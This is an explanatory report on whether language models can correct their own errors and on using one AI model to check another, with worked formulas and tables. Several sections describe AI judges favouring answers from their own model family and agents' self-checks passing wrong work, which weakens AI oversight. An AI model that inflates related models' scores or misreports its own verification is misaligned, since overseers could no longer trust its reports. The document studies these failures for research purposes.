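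Some of the earlier gains arose because the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model reached the right answer. A review could therefore correct a wrong answer but never replace a right one with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Another gain arose because the review instruction explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after reviewing it.

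"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" concludes that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. When asked to review its answers to mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of them. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than the reverse.

### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

Whether a review raises accuracy depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang gives the net effect as

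change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

A model that is nearly always right can become less accurate when it revises its own answers, because it has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. If it starts at 95 percent accuracy, fixes 35 percent of its errors and spoils 2 percent of its right answers, its accuracy falls by 0.15 points. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 50 percent gains 16.5 points.

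Zhang tested 29 models with publicly available weights on three question types. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question type. Accuracy fell most often on yes-or-no questions about a short passage, where 20 of 28 models did worse.

Newer results are more favourable where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT problems, reasoning tests and word games. When the models reviewed their own answers to the SAT problems without feedback, they removed about two thirds of their errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100 percent. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for problems like these.

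The table applies Zhang's formula to two of Zhang's results and two from Stav and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
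| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 57.5% | 0.7% | +22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 18.6% | 51.5% | +7.0 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had many more right answers to begin with. The smaller model gained accuracy, but its starting score was very low for school mathematics, so part of the gain may come from a second chance to work out the problem.

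The Gemini rows show why a higher score is weak evidence that a model recognises its own errors. On SAT, Gemini corrected most of its wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it gained seven points while abandoning more than half of its right answers, many of which were probably guesses. A user who saw only the improved score could not tell which kind of review had produced it.

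Stav and colleagues also compared subtasks within one reasoning test and found that reviews helped more where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65), although other AI models rated how verifiable each subtask was. Where no clear standard exists, a model may revise for the sake of revising. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score dropped.

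### Telling a model to doubt itself

People often try to improve a model's review of its own answers by rewording the instruction. Zhang compared five wordings on the yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Wordings that pressed the model harder to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

An instruction such as "You may be wrong, so check your work" combines an expression of doubt with a request to check. Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2027) tested the two separately in *DoubtBench*. They gave six small models 6,400 puzzles with exact answers and added the doubt, the request to check, both or neither before the model answered. They also ran a condition that asked for brevity and a test with reworded puzzles, collecting 423,600 responses in all.

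When the prompt did not already ask Qwen 2.5 7B to show its working, a request to check raised accuracy by 15.0 points, and adding an expression of doubt contributed only another 0.6. Doubt alone raised accuracy by 12.1 points, so testing only doubt would have made it seem responsible for the gain. Across all six models, adding doubt to a request to check changed accuracy by between −1.43 and +2.59 points, with three models gaining and three losing. The request to check helped Qwen by 7.7 points on average, but no other model by more than 1.8. Ahuja and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction, so other wordings might work better or worse.

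Repeated self-review does not seem to help much. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small commercial models revise their answers ten times, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Without outside input, the amount of text changed per round fell by 55 percent from the early to the late rounds, while accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed level or declined slightly. When a sequence included one outside check in the third round, the amount of change rebounded by 28 percent.

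DeVilling takes this as evidence of a structural limit on self-correction. The accuracy result supports that claim better than the fact that the models stopped changing their text, since a model that had settled on the right answer would also stop. The rebound shows that new information made the models rewrite more, but not that they rewrote correctly. The SAT results count against a general limit. A model that tests its solution clause by clause receives no new facts, but it does a computation it may not have done before.

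### Correction during the reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before their final answer, often including phrases such as "wait, let me check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 worked solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They counted everything after a model first reached a possible answer as reflection. Over 90 percent of these reflections confirmed the answer the model had already reached. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections made up 17 to 48 percent of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

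Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on solutions that contained different amounts of reflection. Training on the most reflective solutions raised first-answer accuracy by an average of 3.75 points, but the benefit from later reflection grew by only 0.3, so the models improved mainly by avoiding errors rather than catching them afterwards.

Models do correct themselves before they reach an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) separates checks of single steps from checks of a finished solution, and found 19 of the former per solution and 6 of the latter. Checks of single steps often led the model to replace a faulty step before building on it. Checks of the finished solution mostly restated the answer, whether or not it was right. The two studies are compatible because, by the time a reasoning model reaches an answer, it has already corrected many of the errors it can recognise,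 and its own checks tend to miss those that remain.

A similar imbalance appears when agents can run commands and inspect the results. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* covers ten agents, which checked their work in more than 99 percent of cases. When a check reported an error, the error was real about 93 percent of the time. Clean results were far less informative because many wrong solutions also passed. The paper's measure of how far a clean result can be trusted averaged only 52 percent. A user therefore has much more reason to trust such an agent when it reports a fault in its own work than when it reports none.

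### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it does not use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. If the model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of arithmetic knowledge cannot explain the failure.

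Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

If a model recovers from 80 percent of the errors in the user's text but only 28 percent of those in its own, its blind spot is 65 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models that do not write out extended reasoning. For reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered from errors in their own text more often than from errors in the user's.

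The difference seems to come largely from training data. Ordinary training dialogues show polished answers and hardly ever contain words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while solutions written by reasoning models contain many. When Tsui trained one ordinary model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89 percent.

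These percentages are for planted errors, which the model had no tendency to make itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. Moving an error out of the model's own reply therefore helps the model catch some natural errors, but it still misses most of them.

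*Verification Mirage* (2026) suggests that a model's errors survive its own checks because it accepts them more readily than other models' errors. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own and those of the other five. Each judgement took place in a fresh conversation that did not show who had written the answer. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are to all the models. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were still higher when it was the model's own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those odds, a model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70 to 90 percent of comparable errors of its own. Because authorship was hidden, the most likely explanation is that whatever produced the error also made it look right to the model.

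The plausibility of the error also matters. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a model on wrong answers that it had not written. The model changed the answer in 99 percent of cases when the wrong answer belonged to an unrelated question, and in 75 percent when it was a plausible alternative. A model's own errors are likely to be plausible, since they were plausible enough for the model to write.

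### What a model's confidence is worth

A model that cannot correct an error might still flag it as doubtful. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether each answer was true or false. The probability a model gave to "true" was its confidence. Phalod scored these confidence values by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

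On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen-7B's self-check scored 0.886. The average probability it gave the words of its answer, which is available without a second question, scored only 0.555. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same model's self-check scored 0.667. TinyLlama's scored 0.363, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. We would expect this if the misconception that leads a model to an answer also leads it to approve that answer, although Phalod cautions that two tests cannot isolate the cause. Rewording the question raised Qwen-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

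When a model writes "I am 90 percent sure", it may not be reporting any internal state that tracks its accuracy. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) proposes two conditions for treating a model's report about itself as evidence. The report must refer to the model that produces it, and the state it describes must be one of its causes. Small models' statements about consciousness did not meet these conditions, and Šekrst traced many of the statements to example dialogues used in training. A model could likewise learn from its training examples to write "I am 90 percent sure" where people tend to write it.

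For confidence, the evidence points to a partial connection. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a model's internal activations. Orgad and colleagues, whose work Agolli describes, found that for one model and one set of questions, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, on the same scale as Phalod's, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a probe was also much better than stated confidence at predicting which of its own errors Qwen 2.5 7B would recognise, scoring 0.92 against 0.66.

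Some of this internal information affects what models do. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence predicts whether it will abandon an answer when someone disagrees. Models' reports about themselves draw on this information less reliably. Agolli also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions about when to decline to answer, and Lindsey, who planted known concepts in models' activations and found that the best models could report them only about a fifth of the time. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews work of this kind and concludes that current models have "quasi-introspection", with incomplete access to their own workings.

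### Should self-criticism overrule a conclusion?

If a system's activations contain information about its errors that the system cannot use when criticizing itself, its criticism may be wrong in cases where its conclusion is right. Agolli bases an argument on this possibility.

An AI agent uses sound reasoning to conclude that a piece of software has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The evaluator doesn't identify a specific error, and the warning is wrong in this case. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion anyway.

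The code is first-order evidence, since it bears directly on whether there is a flaw. The warning is higher-order evidence, which concerns whether the agent reasoned well. The agent is in a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia, because it believes something while also believing that its evidence does not justify the belief. A designer could prevent this with a rule, which Agolli calls the veto, that withdraws every conclusion that fails the self-assessment.

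Even if it is irrational to hold both attitudes together, it does not follow that rationality requires the veto, because the conclusion may not be the one to give up. Philosophers hold three main positions on misleading higher-order evidence.

- On defeat views, which David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz have defended, the warning removes the justification that the code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion. Otherwise it could reason that there is a flaw, that its evidence does not support this, and that its evidence must therefore be misleading. It could dismiss any warning in this way, which is a form of bootstrapping.
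- On the right-reason view, which Titelbaum defends, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Since the agent's reasoning was in fact sound, it should reject the warning and keep its conclusion.
- On level-splitting views, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson have defended, the code can still justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the belief that the conclusion is unjustified. The agent may rationally hold both.

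A defender of the veto does not have to settle this dispute. If the agent cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, it must either keep all the conclusions that receive warnings or give them all up. Giving them all up does better when most warnings are accurate. Lasonen-Aarnio uses a similar argument to criticise people who ignore credible warnings, even though she thinks their beliefs can still be justified. She accepts that heeding only the accurate warnings would be better still, but doubts that people can normally do so, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

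The defence therefore needs the premise, which Agolli calls No Discrimination, that the agent cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always deferring. This premise could be false of an AI system, because the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion might respond to an internal signal of sound reasoning that the self-assessment cannot consult. Agolli calls such a system dissociated and accepts that nobody has yet shown that one exists. The probe studies do not show this because they measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning.

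### Agolli's worked example

Suppose 1,000 conclusions have each received a warning. The reasoning was faulty in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a faulty one loses one point, and giving up either kind scores zero. Giving up every conclusion scores 0, and keeping every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800.

Now suppose that an internal signal is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the faulty ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 faulty ones and scores 50, so always deferring is no longer the best policy.

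Agolli then gives the self-assessment evidence that the signal does not reflect, such as the result of an imperfect check. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the result is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

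The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of these, so imposing the veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. A self-assessment that is very accurate overall can thus still do harm as a veto, because the veto acts only on disagreements, where the self-assessment may be least accurate.

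The agent's self-criticism is still useful. Among the conclusions that the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that its self-assessment rejects are faulty, compared with 1 of the 39 that it approves. Suppose that verifying a conclusion before reporting it takes 0.2 points off the score, and that reports are scored like kept conclusions. Reporting all 101 rejected conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points. Verifying them first and reporting only the sound ones would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Verifying the 39 approved conclusions would lower the score.

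A disagreement between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment does not by itself show which is wrong. In another of Agolli's cases, an auditing agent concludes that someone has paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although the numbers in that ledger are not unique. When the agent assesses its own work, it rightly objects to this conclusion and should abandon it. Training a system to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not solve the problem, because the system could learn to approve whatever it concludes.

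Agolli's alternative, Comparative Authority, is that a negative self-assessment should lead to further scrutiny but not automatically make the agent withdraw its conclusion. Designers should make withdrawal automatic only if they have evidence that this helps in cases where the agent would otherwise keep its conclusion. The agent may still delay an action or add a caveat to a report in response to the self-assessment, since acting on a doubtful conclusion can be unwise even when keeping it is reasonable.

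### How strong is the argument?

The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes a very good signal. When nine warnings in ten are accurate, the agent does better than always deferring only if the signal is more than nine times as common in sound cases as in faulty ones. In Agolli's example, it is 19 times as common. If the signal were present in 20 percent of the faulty cases instead of 5, the agent would keep 180 faulty conclusions and score −85, which is worse than always deferring.

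Agolli's signal would reach 0.95 on Phalod's scale, while the probe that Orgad and colleagues trained reached 0.85. If the strength of a 0.85 signal follows one bell curve in sound cases and another of equal width in faulty ones, the best policy would keep only about 34 of the 1,000 conclusions, 22 of them sound, for a score of about 11. That still beats deference, but by much less than Agolli's signal would. The estimate also assumes that the probe measures soundness and works equally well after a warning.

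In roughly parallel experiments on revision, Zhang trained classifiers to decide, from features of a model's first answer, whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. So features of a first answer can sometimes indicate whether it is worth keeping. For Qwen3-Coder on questions about causation, however, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, while using the classifier left it at 56.1. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

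Comparative Authority does not always count against a veto. The terminal agents' error reports were right about 93 percent of the time, so withdrawing a solution after such a report would usually be correct. But that figure covers every reported error, while Agolli's test concerns only solutions the agent would otherwise have kept.

The test also requires someone to check the disputed conclusions against the facts. A system cannot do this using only its own signal and self-assessment, just as Roxanne could not test her gauge by reading it. Designers who have the results of this check could add them to the self-assessment, which would then accept the conclusions worth keeping, and the conflict would disappear. Agolli favours this repair, provided that the self-assessment keeps its own independent checks. The argument is therefore strongest against designers who impose a veto because a self-assessment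 has a good overall record, without looking at how it performs when it conflicts with the signal.

To test whether dissociated systems exist, Agolli proposes strengthening or weakening the internal signal while leaving the warning unchanged. In a dissociated system, this should change which conclusions the system keeps but not how it assesses them. When the signal is strong, changing the evaluator's record should change the assessments but not which conclusions the system keeps. Researchers would also need examples of true conclusions reached by bad reasoning, and of false ones reached by good reasoning from misleading information, to tell a signal of soundness from a signal of correctness.

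## When one AI model checks another

Since models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, an obvious remedy is to have a different model do the review. The user with the contract does this by pasting the summary into a second assistant. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes UK executives doing the same, and reports a survey in which 56 percent had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. AI developers use language models as judges on a much larger scale, to score other models' answers in published tests and to supply the reward during training.

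### Why a different model can make the same mistake

Models from rival companies learn from much of the same public text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that if training consistently encodes an error, every answer sampled from the model will repeat it. Taking a majority vote among ten answers then won't reveal the error, and neither will asking another company's model that learned it from the same web pages.

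Developers also build and train their models in similar ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that the trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The paper's preliminary analysis suggests that switching to an unusual architecture may not be enough to make the mistakes more varied again.

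Sometimes one model is trained directly on another's output. Perplexity's Decider returns verdicts with probabilities and writes no prose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares it with several judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Decider's published training code uses a model from the same family as Luna to label artificial examples, so Decider and Luna may share errors even though different companies released them.

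Shared preferences can matter as much as shared beliefs. Liu and colleagues list several known biases of AI judges, including preferences for longer answers and for their own writing. If the assistant that summarised the contract and the one reviewing the summary both learned to favour confident, orderly prose, a well-written summary with the wrong notice period has a good chance of passing review.

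### How many errors get past two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors, and let *c* be the correlation between their misses. The formula that Gorbett and colleagues give for false agreement then simplifies to

share of errors that both miss = *p*² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If each checker misses 20 percent of errors, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.04 + 0.16*c*, where *c* is the correlation between their misses. We can borrow realistic values of *c* from a study with 416 human raters, which found correlations of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between models. Those correlations describe how far people and models answered the same questions correctly, not how far they caught the same errors, so the middle rows of the table are only illustrations.

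| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 47% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.60, using both reduces the share of missed errors from 20 percent to 13.6 percent. A user who assumed the misses were independent would expect 4 percent.

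More checkers may not help much. The formula describes, for instance, a pair of checkers that share one verdict with probability *c* and otherwise judge separately. If a whole panel behaved this way, every member would miss the same errors at least *c* × *p* of the time, however many members it had. At a correlation of 0.60, that is 12 percent. By contrast, ten independent checkers would all miss the same error about once in ten million.

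### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately but from the same specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

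Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Two checkers can miss the same errors without copying each other when some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose that a fifth of the errors in contract summaries are subtle, and that any checker misses 80 percent of the subtle ones and 5 percent of the rest. Each checker then misses 20 percent overall. Even if two checkers judge each summary separately, they will miss the same 13 percent of the errors, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 between their misses. Using a checker from another company doesn't reduce this overlap, because the difficulty comes from the contracts.

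### How alike models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models make the same mistakes on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, each question had three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. These pairs were drawn from 71 models. In the second set, questions usually had nine wrong options, and pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42 percent of their joint errors, compared with 13 percent by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated relationship between them.

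More accurate pairs of models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with another measure, which compares two models' agreement with what chance would produce given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on ten-option questions would agree on about 81 percent of them if they answered independently. If they agree on 90 percent, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The full version of this measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity was higher in the more accurate bands.

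Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this rise. If the key is wrong on a question, every good model will be marked wrong in the same way, and such questions make up a growing share of a model's recorded errors as its real errors disappear. Goel and colleagues tested whether hard questions explain the trend and found that similarity was only slightly higher on them.

### What happens when models act as judges

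Correlated errors distort a judge's scores in a predictable direction. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the judge's own answers are the answer key, so the judge marks another model right whenever the two agree. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions they both miss, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model that answers all of the judge's 80 correctly and 10 more gets no credit for the extra 10. If it shares six of the judge's ten remaining errors, it scores 86 instead of 90.

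In tests, AI judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and marked down more accurate models. This makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

AI judges that grade free-text answers have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine judges use only their own knowledge to decide whether answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions were right. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 percent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). Public rankings often exclude the judge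 from the comparison to prevent favouritism, but models that resemble the judge keep their advantage.

These results show a correlation, and they come from models that are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer models in September and October 2026, on 5,003 judgements that people had also made about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. They compared two decision models, the Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, with three language models that reason before giving a verdict. One might expect such different designs to make different mistakes.

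The three language models mostly repeated the confident errors of Jev and the Decider. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, and looked at the language models' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. The expected rate is based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label, so it already accounts for a judge that is harsh in general. For the Decider, the language models repeated 86.5 percent of the confident errors, compared with 47.9 percent expected. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors and 79.8 percent of the Decider's.

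Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Where several people rated each text, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges may also have lacked information the raters had, since most raters worked from each dataset's own instructions while the judges read rewritten criteria. But the judges also repeated errors on texts where the raters all agreed. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate the possible causes.

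### When another model's answer counts as an observation

An AI agent works through a task in steps and can call tools along the way. Suppose an agent reviewing the contract calls one tool to fetch clause 14, then another named "contract expert", which is a second language model. The second model replies that the notice period is 30 days. Many agent frameworks add both results to the agent's working text under the same heading, as tool output, which gives the second model's opinion the same status as the clause itself.

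*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and is then treated as an observation, although nothing has happened to justify the change. On the paper's definition, a step strengthens a claim's justification only if it adds a new observation or a new rule of inference whose correctness someone has established independently, and sending the claim through a tool adds neither.

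They then argue that a common type of agent cannot avoid circular justification.

**Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing.** Circular justification is inevitable in an agent system if:

1. the system treats the agent's statements and its tools' outputs as the same type of claim;
2. it accepts tool outputs as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them;
3. it decides how firmly the agent may assert a claim, and claims written by language models can influence that decision.

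In the proof, the agent makes a claim and passes it to the expert tool, which returns a second claim. The system records the second claim as an observation (assumption 2), and this observation helps determine whether the agent may assert the first claim (assumption 3). But both claims are of the same type and came from the same kind of process, so one claim of that type has helped license another. Using a better model as the expert would not help, because the system would still misclassify the model's output as an observation.

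A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting assumption 2. Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling each tool as an observer, a computation or a generator. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports the state of the world. A computation, such as a sorting routine, transforms existing observations in a fixed way. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims, which the system should never record as observations.

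With these labels, an auditor who later asks why the agent reported 30 days could see that the answer rested on an opinion, and could then read clause 14. But the theorem does not fully support Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion that evaluation by language models is "structurally unsound" whenever a system lacks such labels. Their proof shows that one model's claim affects the standing of another's, which is circular in Roxanne's sense only if the two models amount to a single source. The more correlated their errors are, the closer the two models come to being one source. For the pair in the table with a correlation of 0.60, the second checker lets through 68 percent of the errors that the first one missed. If it also approves 95 percent of correct answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 1.4. This is more evidence than Roxanne got from her gauge, but it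 is weak, and the software should not give it the same label as the clause.

Labeling something an observer also does not guarantee much by itself. For example, a database query accurately reports what is in the database, including any figure that a language model put there.

### Judging without an answer key

Clause 14 of the contract settles the question. Many judgements, such as which of two research projects is the better idea, have nothing similar to settle them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgement, using proposals for AI safety research.

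The only available standard was the opinion of experienced researchers, who often disagreed. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. Researchers agreed an estimated 53 percent of the time before discussion, and 68 percent of the time among revised preferences they held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limiting how often any proposal appeared, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

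The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at other work.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with researchers 69 percent of the time. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one addressed it, a specific fault that training might correct. The researchers may also sometimes be wrong when a model is right, which a test of agreement with researchers cannot detect.

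*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reached similar results using a different method. Six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, predicted which would succeed, and ranked them. A separate program then attempted all of them. The models' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than choosing the experiment the model had written first. Teams of agents cost more than single agents without clearly producing better proposals. The test itself relies on AI models to evaluate AI proposals, though, because three models decided which experiments were valuable.

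### What a second model adds

A second model usually has an advantage over the first model rechecking its own work, because it lacks the extra leniency that models in the medical-image study showed towards their own errors.

Choosing a less closely related model also helps, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In its larger dataset, sharing a developer raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. For pairs of average accuracy that shared neither, the rate was still about 40 percent, three times the chance rate.

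Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much combining judges improves accuracy. In their cascades, a decision model judged everything and passed its least confident verdicts to a language model. With the cheaper language models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the threshold for passing on a verdict was chosen using the correct answers. Panels that pooled several judges' verdicts gave no significant gain. The cascades were mainly useful for saving money.

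Comparing a pair of models with only the weaker one can make the gain from pairing look much larger than it is. On a set of learners' essays, putting the Decider in front of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash raised accuracy 17.4 points over Gemini alone. But the Decider alone, in its best configuration, scored 3.7 points higher than the pair. Most of the improvement came from replacing Gemini's verdicts with the Decider's, which were more accurate.

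A second model can be more useful when a person looks into its disagreements with the first, because it then only has to differ from the first model where the first is wrong. How much this helps depends heavily on the task. Only 4 percent of the language models' verdicts on Jev's confident errors differed from Jev's, so a person following up disagreements would have found almost none of those errors. On a set of health questions, 56 percent of the verdicts on the Decider's confident errors differed from the Decider's, so following up disagreements with a typical judge would have exposed more than half of them.

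A weaker model can also contribute if it knows different things. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the smaller models' 79.2. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' errors had initially been less similar. This experiment concerned training, but a weaker model can also be the more useful second checker if its misses overlap less with the first checker's. If the first checker misses 20 percent of errors, adding one that misses 15 percent leaves 11.6 percent undetected when the correlation between their misses is 0.6. Adding one that misses 30 percent leaves 7.8 percent undetected when the correlation is 0.1.

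## When the system supplies the evidence used to check it

A second model can only compare a summary with the text it receives. If the user pastes in the contract summary and the quotation beneath it, but not the contract, the second assistant will find that both give 30 days. Even if it reads more carefully than the first assistant and shares none of its errors, it will approve the wrong figure, because the first assistant chose the quotation.

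Whether this kind of check catches an error depends on when the error entered. Suppose an assistant summarizes a contract's notice period and quotes the clause it used. When it gets the period wrong, 70 percent of the time it has picked the wrong clause, and 30 percent of the time it has miscopied the number from the right one. If it picks the wrong clause, the quotation and the summary both come from that clause, so they agree. If it miscopies the number, only the summary is wrong, and the quotation exposes the error. Comparing the two therefore catches 30 percent of the errors. If correct summaries always match their quotations, a match multiplies the odds that the summary is right by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. For an assistant that is right nine times in ten, that raises the probability from 90 percent to about 93. Reading the contract would catch both kinds of error.

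### Summaries and citations

Someone who reads a summary instead of the document can notice if the summary contradicts itself or conflicts with something they already know. They are unlikely to notice that a qualification was left out, because nothing in the summary shows that the document contained one.

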